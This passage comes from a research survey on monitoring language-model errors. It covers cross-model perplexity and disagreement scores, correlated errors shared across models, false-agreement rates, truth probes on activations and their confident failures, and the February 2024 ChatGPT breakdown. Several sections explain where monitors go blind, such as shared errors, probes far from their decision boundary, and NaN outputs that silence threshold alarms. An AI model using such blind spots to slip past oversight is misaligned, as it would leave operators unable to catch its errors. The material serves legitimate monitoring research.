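| 1942 | 0.98, 0.04 | 5.05 | 0.18 |

For 1942, CMP is one divided by the square root of 0.98 × 0.04, or 5.05. The calculation does not use the generator's confidence, so CMP can be high even when the generator gives 1942 a probability of 0.99.

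CME is the same for both answers because the entropy at a position depends on the tokens before it, not on the token the generator chose there. So for a one-token answer, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, CME does not depend on the generator's answer. It measures how unsure the verifier is about the question. This can still help predict errors, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another, but it is not strictly a measure of disagreement.

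### Where the second model helps

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and paired each generator with a verifier at least as accurate. The table shows mean AUROCs for detecting the generator's wrong answers.

| Test | Generator's own entropy | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA, with a supporting text | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
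| TriviaQA, without a supporting text | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

CMP did best on MMLU, where it beat the generator's own entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs. In the best pair, Qwen-7B checked answers from OLMo-7B, and CMP had an AUROC of 0.896. OLMo's own entropy scored 0.503, about the same as guessing, so almost all of the useful information came from the second model.

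Results for OLMo-7B with a different verifier, Llama-3-8B, show that the improvement comes from cases where OLMo is wrong and Llama is right. The average CMP in those cases was about nine times as high as in the others, while OLMo's own entropy was about the same regardless of which model was right or wrong. CMP did not show a similar increase when both models were wrong.

On TriviaQA, the generator's own entropy had a higher AUROC than both second-model measures, CMP and CME, in 11 of the 29 pairings. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B with Qwen-7B as its verifier, on questions with a supporting text. Mistral's entropy scored 0.847 and CMP scored 0.421, so CMP tended to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they lacked the same knowledge. CMP can also penalise a right answer because the verifier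 would have worded it differently.

A more accurate verifier helped on TriviaQA, where CMP averaged 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. On MMLU the gap made no clear difference. The experiments do not cover verifiers that are less accurate than the generator, which is what an operator would have to use to check the strongest available model.

Letting the verifier write its own answer takes more compute but usually works better. Among pairs where the verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate than the generator, checking whether the two answers differed gave a mean AUROC of 0.76 on MMLU, just above CMP, and 0.90 on GSM8K, far above CMP's 0.62. Asking the verifier whether the generator's answer was correct did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53 on MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA. At least for models this small, an operator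 should compare the two models' answers rather than ask the verifier for a verdict.

### Combining self-consistency with disagreement

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare sampled answers from several models. Their method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for models whose probabilities are not available. They start with the similarity of two answers in meaning, which is 1 when the meanings are identical, and define three quantities:

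AU = 1 − (average similarity between two answers from the model)

TU = 1 − (average similarity between an answer from the model and an answer from another model)

EU = TU − AU

The letters stand for aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty. "Aleatoric" means something different here than it did for classifiers, because AU measures how much a model's own answers vary, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model always answers 1942. Of four other models, three always answer 1941 and one always answers 1942. If we count similarity as 1 for the same year and 0 for different years, AU is 0 because the model's answers are all the same. TU is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, and EU is also 0.75.

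Hamidieh and colleagues present total uncertainty (TU) as the sum of aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU), but the model's similarity to itself cancels out in that sum, leaving only the average distance between its answers and those of the other models. A model whose answers vary still tends to get a high TU, because its answers cannot all match the other models' answers.

In their main experiments, Hamidieh and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies, with 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, including factual questions, translation, summarisation and mathematics. To keep the comparison fair, they drew ten answers for each measure, all from one model for AU and two from each of the five models for TU. They measured the similarity between answers with a model that converts sentences into vectors, and used a larger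 language model to grade each answer as correct or incorrect.

The most relevant test for confident errors used the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where the model nearly always repeated itself. Among these, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so the other models supplied information that repeated sampling had missed.

With all tasks pooled, TU did modestly better than AU, with an AUROC of 0.746 against 0.707. The gain was much larger on some tasks, at 0.15 on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), 0.14 on questions about a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German. It was small on mathematics and on tasks where good answers can differ. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though at 0.58 TU is still weak evidence about any single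 answer.

EU worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. On these tasks, the models agree on the right answer but tend to give different answers when they are wrong, so the method depends on different models making different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

Models share wrong answers much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, which had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither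 company had publicly described a connection.

Some of this agreement may occur because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, but a monitor would still miss the shared errors.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They measured similarity as:

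similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so two models do not count as similar merely because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

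Similarity also affects models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, and each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even when the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

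These models are now old, but shared errors persist in newer ones. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, ran an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Models from different providers made confident errors on the same questions more often than their separate error rates would predict.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

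effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that the pairwise correlation among 67 models underestimated how often they all failed together on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model. With only a few options, some model is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of models look more diverse than it is.

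The highest reported correlation is weak evidence that models reason alike, and it is not comparable with the other correlations in this section. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no events that had already been resolved, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors include the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up. If half the events happen, and two forecasters make guesses that have a standard deviation of 0.25 and are unrelated to each other or to the outcomes, the variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.0625 for the guesses. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8.

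### The rate of false agreement

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies false agreement, its term for two models accepting the same false claim. A disagreement monitor cannot detect this.

Consider only claims that are false. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model wrongly accepts a claim and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the false agreement rate. By definition, the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is that average minus p₁p₂. It also equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1−p)). Therefore:

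false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates. A related quantity, coverage, is the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − (false agreement) / (lower error rate)

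Suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both models accept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgement from its activations and found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families. A correlation of that size multiplies the number of undetected errors by more than four.

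### Finding shared errors without the right answers

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by using complement pairs, in which exactly one of two claims is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, which is clear without checking the arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, because the false agreement rate cannot be lower.

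Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip.

If both models flip the same pair, their answers are perfectly consistent. If the other claim in the pair were the true one, both models would be right, and everything a monitor can observe would be the same. The consistency floor is therefore the highest lower bound available without knowing the right answers or making further assumptions.

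A confident error is likely to be a flip. A model that confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the war should accept the claim that it entered in 1942 and reject the claim that it did not. The consistency floor is better at catching models that accept too much than at catching flips.

The experiments used 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and five datasets of true and false claims, four of which had usable complement pairs. When the models answered yes or no, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a bias towards "yes", since a model that answers yes to everything accepts both claims in every pair. When Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for "yes" to reduce the bias, the share fell to 30% to 78%.

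With the same correction, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false on three of the datasets. The floor, which is computed without labels, was only 2% to 11%. Both ranges come from medians over many pairs of models. The method also relies on well-formed pairs of claims, because if both claims in a pair were true, two correct models would appear to share an error.

### Probes and model families

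A monitor with access to a model's activations can compare probes instead of answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to classify claims as true or false. The table covers the simpler kind, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and for false claims. Gorbett and colleagues set the threshold for each model's outputs so that the model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

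| | Yes-or-no outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. The comparison also favours the probes because only they had labelled training examples. On average, a second probe exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

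Operators often choose a checker from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that this simple approach had worked better than several more complex ones. It may be a good choice among those alternatives, but the benefit in Gorbett and colleagues' study was small. With the simpler probes, the correlation was lower for pairs across families than for pairs within a family (0.26 versus 0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With logistic regression probes, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35 versus 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies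 made the models.

The small benefit partly reflects the error rates in this study, which averaged about 20% for these probes. At such rates, even independent errors often coincide, so correlation matters more for accurate models. If two models had error rates of 10% and 5%, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%, a reduction of nearly a quarter instead of about a tenth. Diversity may therefore help operators of accurate systems more than the study's averages suggest, provided the second model is not much less accurate than the first.

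Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the activations of both models to find false agreements among the claims that two probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 when the training and test claims came from the same dataset, but averaged only 0.64 or 0.66, depending on the kind of probe, on datasets left out of training. With the simpler probes, it did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 such tests, so reviewers who relied on it would have checked the wrong claims.

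The detector worked just as well with activations from only one of the two models, so shared errors seem to leave signs in each model that can be detected without comparing the two. A simpler score, which needed no examples of false agreement, ranks claims by how close the less certain of the two probes is to changing its classification. With logistic probes, it had an AUROC of 0.77. For a new kind of input without labels, this score seems a better starting point than a detector trained on other kinds of input.

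### Which model is wrong?

If two models give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not identify which. Past error rates can help. When two models disagree about a false claim, the chance that the first is at fault is:

(p₁ − false agreement) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2 × false agreement)

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the less accurate one is wrong in 68% of their disagreements when errors are independent, and in 74% when the errors have a correlation of 0.26. An operator who always blamed that model would therefore be mistaken at least a quarter of the time. The same calculation applies to true claims, using the rates at which the models wrongly reject them. An operator needs labelled examples to estimate either set of rates.

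Checking a model against weaker ones can make its errors harder to detect, as Hamidieh and colleagues' mathematics results show. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of their five models, with 69% of its answers correct, while two of the others were below 40%. Adding the other models' answers lowered the AUROC for detecting Llama's errors from 0.727 to 0.626, because disagreement was often high when the other models were wrong.

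CMP has the same problem, since a verifier that can't produce the right answer may give it a low probability. CME may help interpret a high CMP. In the earlier example, CMP is high for 1942 and CME is low because the verifier gives another answer a much higher probability. If both are high, the verifier may be unable to answer the question. This interpretation follows from the formulas, but Gorbett and Jana tested the two scores separately.

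A third model allows a majority vote, but two models that share an error will outvote the one that is right. More elaborate statistical methods can fail in the same way. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each rater's error rate from agreement among several raters, usually assuming that they err independently. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of false agreement. For yes-or-no outputs on a set of film reviews, the true rate of false agreement exceeded the estimated limit in 51 of 78 pairs of models. The method had treated shared errors as evidence of accuracy, and it could also count a correct answer as an error when only one model gave it.

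### Does disagreement mark an error or a breakdown?

When two models disagree about a question, either one could be making a confident error, lack the relevant knowledge or have broken down, or the question could have several good answers. The experiments on CMP, TU and false agreement all used working models, so they do not measure how well any of these scores detects a breakdown.

The closest case to a broken model is a very weak generator, Gemma-3-270M, which got only 5% of the GSM8K problems right. CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.515 on its answers over four verifiers. When nearly every answer is wrong, there are few right answers for a score to separate from the rest. A badly broken model would probably cause the same difficulty. To detect the breakdown, the operator would have to compare the overall level of disagreement with its normal level, because ranking individual answers would help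 little.

Suppose two healthy models disagree on 30 of a fixed set of 200 questions. If one of them acquires a new confident error, the count may rise to 31. A fault that affects many inputs could raise it to 60, well beyond the variation of about five questions expected by chance if the disagreements were independent. As with contradictions within one model, comparing with a trusted copy can then help show which model has changed.

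CMP could miss even an obvious breakdown, because language models tend to predict that a repeated string will continue. Suppose a broken generator produces 100 exclamation marks, and the verifier gives the first a probability of 0.0001 and each of the others 0.95. The first token has little effect on the average, so CMP is only 1.15. The CMP for 1942 is 5.05, so a monitor would rank the exclamation marks as more trustworthy than the confident error. Scoring the first token separately would reveal the problem, because its CMP alone is 10,000. Letting the verifier write its own answer would also reveal it.

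Neither remedy helps if both models break down together. Two models that run on the same faulty serving software, or receive the same corrupted input, may produce matching nonsense. Running the verifier on separate hardware and software would avoid the shared software fault but not the corrupted input.

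## Do a model's internal activations show errors that its answers hide?

When a model wrongly answers 1942 with high confidence, its output probabilities do not reveal the error, and a second model may have learned the same mistake. A monitor with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers the model calculates at each layer before it chooses a token. The output probabilities depend on the activations but do not preserve all the information in them, so the activations may contain a sign of the error that does not appear in the answer.

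### How a probe is trained and tested

Researchers usually look for such signs with a probe. They collect examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, run each one through the model, and record the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over several. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The model itself does not change. Most probes are linear:

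score = w · x + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and marks the probe's decision boundary, while a score of 4 gives 0.98. Only changes in x along the direction of w affect the score.

Researchers test the probe on held-out examples, but this is a weak test if the words alone are enough to predict the label. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that alarming words appeared in both classes. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. On a second set of prompts, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes had partly learned to detect whether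 a prompt sounded harmful, since they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in that set that did.

Probes can detect wrong answers better than output probabilities do, but not always. The table shows AUROCs from *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026). The first figure in each cell is for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the second is for a probe on the last token.

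| Model | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | 0.597 / 0.706 | 0.774 / 0.739 | 0.757 / 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.591 / 0.794 | 0.774 / 0.812 | 0.635 / 0.703 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.545 / 0.728 | 0.806 / 0.810 | 0.683 / 0.834 |

The probe helped most on TruthfulQA, which is encouraging because a model may repeat the same misconception every time it answers. However, a measure based on Gemma's logits scored 0.790 there, higher than any of the probes.

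Zhou and colleagues also gave the models passages containing false information. A model's uncertainty stayed low on questions it had usually answered correctly but now usually got wrong. They measured uncertainty by applying the vacuity formula to the logits, so the exact values have the same weakness as vacuity. The probe results come from other question sets, so they do not show whether a probe would detect errors caused by a false passage.

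### Cognitive dissonance between probe and answer

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase to mean a mismatch between a model's answer and the answer favoured by a probe of its activations. This is unrelated to dissonance in subjective logic. In their example, a language model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a high probability, while the probe favours "no".

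Some earlier researchers had interpreted such mismatches as lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues distinguished three kinds:

- **Confabulation:** the model's answer is confident and wrong, and the probe is uncertain.
- **Deception:** the answer is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right. The term does not imply any intention to deceive.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others.

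"Confabulation" has yet another meaning here, different from its meanings in the work on semantic entropy and on rephrased questions.

The experiments tested two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for most mismatches. Confident contradictions, or "deception", were rare on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and SciQ (science questions). They were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. The models' direct answers on CREAK were right only 50% to 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Liu, Casper and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results, so some of the apparent deception may have come from the prompt they used.

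The overall comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not. After the researchers finetuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe on two of the three sets. Even without finetuning, the answers contained information that the probe lacked. On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it does not show that the probe is right.

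### Detecting an error and predicting its effect

Errors in a long task can spread because each step builds on the last. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe could detect an error in earlier work and whether it could predict that the error would spoil the final answer.

The researchers generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 1,400 worked solutions to them. In 900 of these, one step had a wrong result and the later steps built on it. The result was one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit, or it came from the wrong operation or the wrong percentage (such as 70% instead of 30%). Because the researchers inserted these errors, the experiment did not test whether a probe detects a model's own mistakes.

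They compared the probe with six signals from the output probabilities:

- the highest entropy at any token
- the average entropy
- the average entropy over the first 20 tokens
- the lowest probability of any top-ranked token
- the average gap between the two most probable tokens
- the average negative log-probability of the chosen tokens

The table shows AUROCs for four models, one of which was run both with and without extended reasoning. The last column covers only solutions with an inserted error. It shows how well the probe predicted whether the error would change the final answer from right to wrong.

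| Model | Probe, detecting the error | Best output signal, detecting the error | Probe, predicting its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe was nearly perfect at detecting inserted errors but no better than guessing at predicting their effect. The experiment's design partly explains this. The probe raised an alarm on 96% to 100% of the corrupted solutions, so its scores could do little to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. The models were also weak at the task, solving only 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted problems without extended reasoning. The comparison group, as the paper's formula defines it, includes problems that a model got wrong with or without the inserted error.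 The result therefore does not show that probes are generally unable to predict wrong answers.

Some of the probes' success may also come from the text itself. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the average of all the tokens already had an AUROC of about 0.91 at the embedding layer, where each token is just a fixed list of numbers and the model has not yet compared tokens. But the later-layer probes learned more than the signs of particular errors. When Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk left one type of error out of training, the probes still detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.916 in every model.

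The models' answers gave little sign of their errors. Without extended reasoning, the models expressed no doubt in any of the 258 solutions checked for each model. When asked for a confidence score, they gave values near 0 or 100%, and the error rates at the two extremes were about the same. Extended reasoning barely changed how well the probe detected errors, but it reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 27.9% to 1.2% on corrupted problems and from 29.1% to 12.8% on uncorrupted ones.

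The researchers then used the probe's alarm to trigger one of three responses. The table gives the results for 65 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B.

| Response to an alarm | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to check its work | 0 | 0 |
| Generate the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four versions of the next step and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

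Regenerating the previous step repaired seven answers and broke one when the error was a wrong unit, but repaired two and broke four when it involved percentages. Sampling four versions repaired four answers and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B, but increased the compute needed to run the model about tenfold. These counts are too small to establish which method is best, but they show that an operator needs to count broken answers as well as repaired ones.

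Regenerating the step also reduced the share of solutions that triggered an alarm to between 32% and 39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. Removing what the probe detected was often not enough to correct the answer.

### Stated confidence at the first wrong step

A simpler approach is to ask a model for its confidence as it works. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), four models solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each of 2,017 flawed solutions. In a separate check against human labels, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 cases.

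Stated confidence barely changed when an error occurred. Depending on the model, mean confidence was between 95.3% and 99.9% in the first wrong step, and between 95.1% and 99.9% in the whole solution so far. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated sound work from flawed work with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561.

Theron next cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same after correct steps to measure the harm from false alarms.

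| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence in the first wrong step | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Errors at which confidence in the solution fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Right final answers after a wrong step marked 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Right final answers after a wrong step marked 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
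| Right final answers after a correct step marked 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Right final answers after a correct step marked 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

The low percentage contained no information about what was wrong, yet it helped every model recover. It also made every model abandon some correct work. Whether it helps overall depends on the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that mark real errors. The break-even point is:

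precision = (loss on correct steps) / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

For Llama, the gain is 10.2 percentage points and the loss is 13.0, so at least 56% of alarms must be real. The minimum is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. The Phi-4 results are based on only 25 problems, so they are much less certain than the others.

Telling Llama to re-examine the work when confidence was below 50% strengthened both effects. After a 10% confidence mark, Llama fixed 32.5% of the flawed solutions but kept only 53.4% of the sound ones. False alarms also add up over a long solution. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm in five sound steps.

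These results cover only the confidence that models state in writing. Theron did not examine activations or token probabilities, and a probe might have detected some of the errors that the stated percentages missed.

### When the probe is confidently wrong

A probe can make confident errors of its own. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, built a physics test that varies a detail irrelevant to the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas, but changing the area from 10 to 80 square metres cut the probability it assigned to that answer by a factor of 2.8.

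The researchers called a problem sensitive if such a change could lower the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5 nats. Half of the 140 labelled problems were sensitive for Qwen. They trained a probe to predict sensitivity before the model answered. Its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier based on the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. This comparison used only 135 problems, so the difference could easily be due to chance. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable problems, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the entropy classifier missed 64%.

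Some of the probe's worst errors were very confident. It gave one electrical problem a 0.966 probability of being sensitive, although the irrelevant detail did not lower the log-probability. It gave another stable problem 0.998. Both resembled sensitive problems, but neither contained an irrelevant number very close to the right answer, the feature that often causes the largest effects. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the type of problem well but the closeness of the numbers poorly.

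Other results support this explanation. Even with the problem itself held out, about 71% of the problems had a closely related problem in the training data. A probe trained on one kind of irrelevant detail did no better than guessing on another kind. When the researchers held out a whole branch of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, but it averaged 0.734 with shuffled labels, so there is no good evidence that the probe works on new branches. Chauhan's probe on Llama-3-8B failed in a similar way when it moved from trivia to unanswerable questions. Probes on two different models can also share errors.

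A monitor can detect some probe errors by checking how close the score is to the decision boundary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, did this for diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. A linear probe looked for unsafe prompts at every step, and the researchers counted the steps at which it was nearly undecided:

hesitation = number of steps with |score| < τ

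Here τ is a chosen margin. The probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 10 to 14 points lower on prompts with at least one such step than on the rest. The gap between the groups with the fewest and the most hesitant steps was about 30 points. Closeness to the boundary predicted failures better than the entropy of the model's output. Liu, Chen and colleagues used this closeness to send difficult prompts to a larger probe.

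This method catches errors when the probe's scores are near the boundary at 0. A probability of 0.998 corresponds to a score of about 6.2, which is far from that boundary. If the probe gave scores like that at every step, a hesitation count would rank a wrong verdict among the most reliable.

### Applying a healthy model's probe to a damaged one

A probe's weights w are fitted to the activations of the model it was trained on. If a fault changes the activations from x to x + δ, the score changes by w · δ. A change at right angles to w doesn't affect the score, however large it is, while a large change along w can produce a confident score in either direction. The formula has no term for whether the activations are abnormal.

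Suppose the system that answers everything with exclamation marks has the same activations for every question. A truth probe would then give every answer the same probability, which might be 0.02 or 0.98. Comparing these probabilities across questions would reveal the problem, as comparing the answers would.

Tests on changed models mostly involve harmless changes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam, then varied the number format and how many inputs the model processed at once. Only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed. The figure rose to 12.9% where rounding differences led the model to generate different text, but stayed below 0.2% where the text matched. Most of the changed verdicts came from changes in what the model had written.

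Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear probes could separate right from wrong answers in three 4-bit models. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) also trained truth probes on quantised models. Since both papers trained new probes, their results don't show whether a probe trained on the original model would still work after quantisation. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to detect attempts to extract private information, found little difference between 4, 8 and 16 bits, but this may only mean that probes trained separately at each precision work about equally well.

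The evidence is mixed on whether probes still work after a model is finetuned. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose. This is possible because even a 35° rotation leaves 82% of the separation along the old direction (cos 35° = 0.82). *NeuroFilter* reports that its probes were less accurate at most layers when moved from Qwen 2.5 7B to the instruction-tuned version, although several later layers kept high accuracy. It recommends retraining the probes. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Tsatsos used layers that had worked well on the base model.

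Khatri had to exclude the case closest to a real breakdown. Gemma-3-4B produced activations too large for a 16-bit number format, and 80% of the stored results became "not a number", the computer's marker for an invalid result. A linear probe would return the same marker. In standard computer arithmetic, an invalid result never counts as exceeding a threshold, so an alarm that sounds only above a threshold would stay silent. A separate check for invalid numbers would easily catch this fault.

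None of the studies found so far applies a truth probe trained on a healthy model to a copy with corrupted weights, so it is unknown how such a probe would behave. Methods designed for corrupted weights look for the damage more directly. When a clean copy is available, *BitFlipScope* locates the fault by comparing the two models' activations and outputs. *LM-Fix* (2025) compares data from the running model with stored reference data, without judging whether the answers make sense. It detected up to 99% of single-bit faults and increased running time by about 1% to 7.7%.

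## What did real breakdowns of deployed language models look like?

In the best-documented breakdowns of deployed language models, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies traced the problem to the software that runs the model or prepares its inputs, not to corrupted weights. Users often noticed these breakdowns before the companies' own tests detected them.

### ChatGPT in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began sending users strings of words that made no sense. A language model outputs tokens as numbers, which software converts into text. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation introduced a bug into the step that selects these numbers, so the model produced slightly wrong ones. The fault was in the inference kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on graphics processors. These kernels gave incorrect results only in certain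 hardware configurations.

OpenAI's first notice, at 11:40 pm, mentioned reports of unexpected responses. Seven minutes later the company said it had identified the issue, and after about seven and a half hours ChatGPT was working normally. AI Incident Database's *Incident 642* (2024) lists press reports from the same day. The failure was obvious to anyone who read the output, so detecting it hardly required a subtle monitor.

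### Three faults in Claude in 2025

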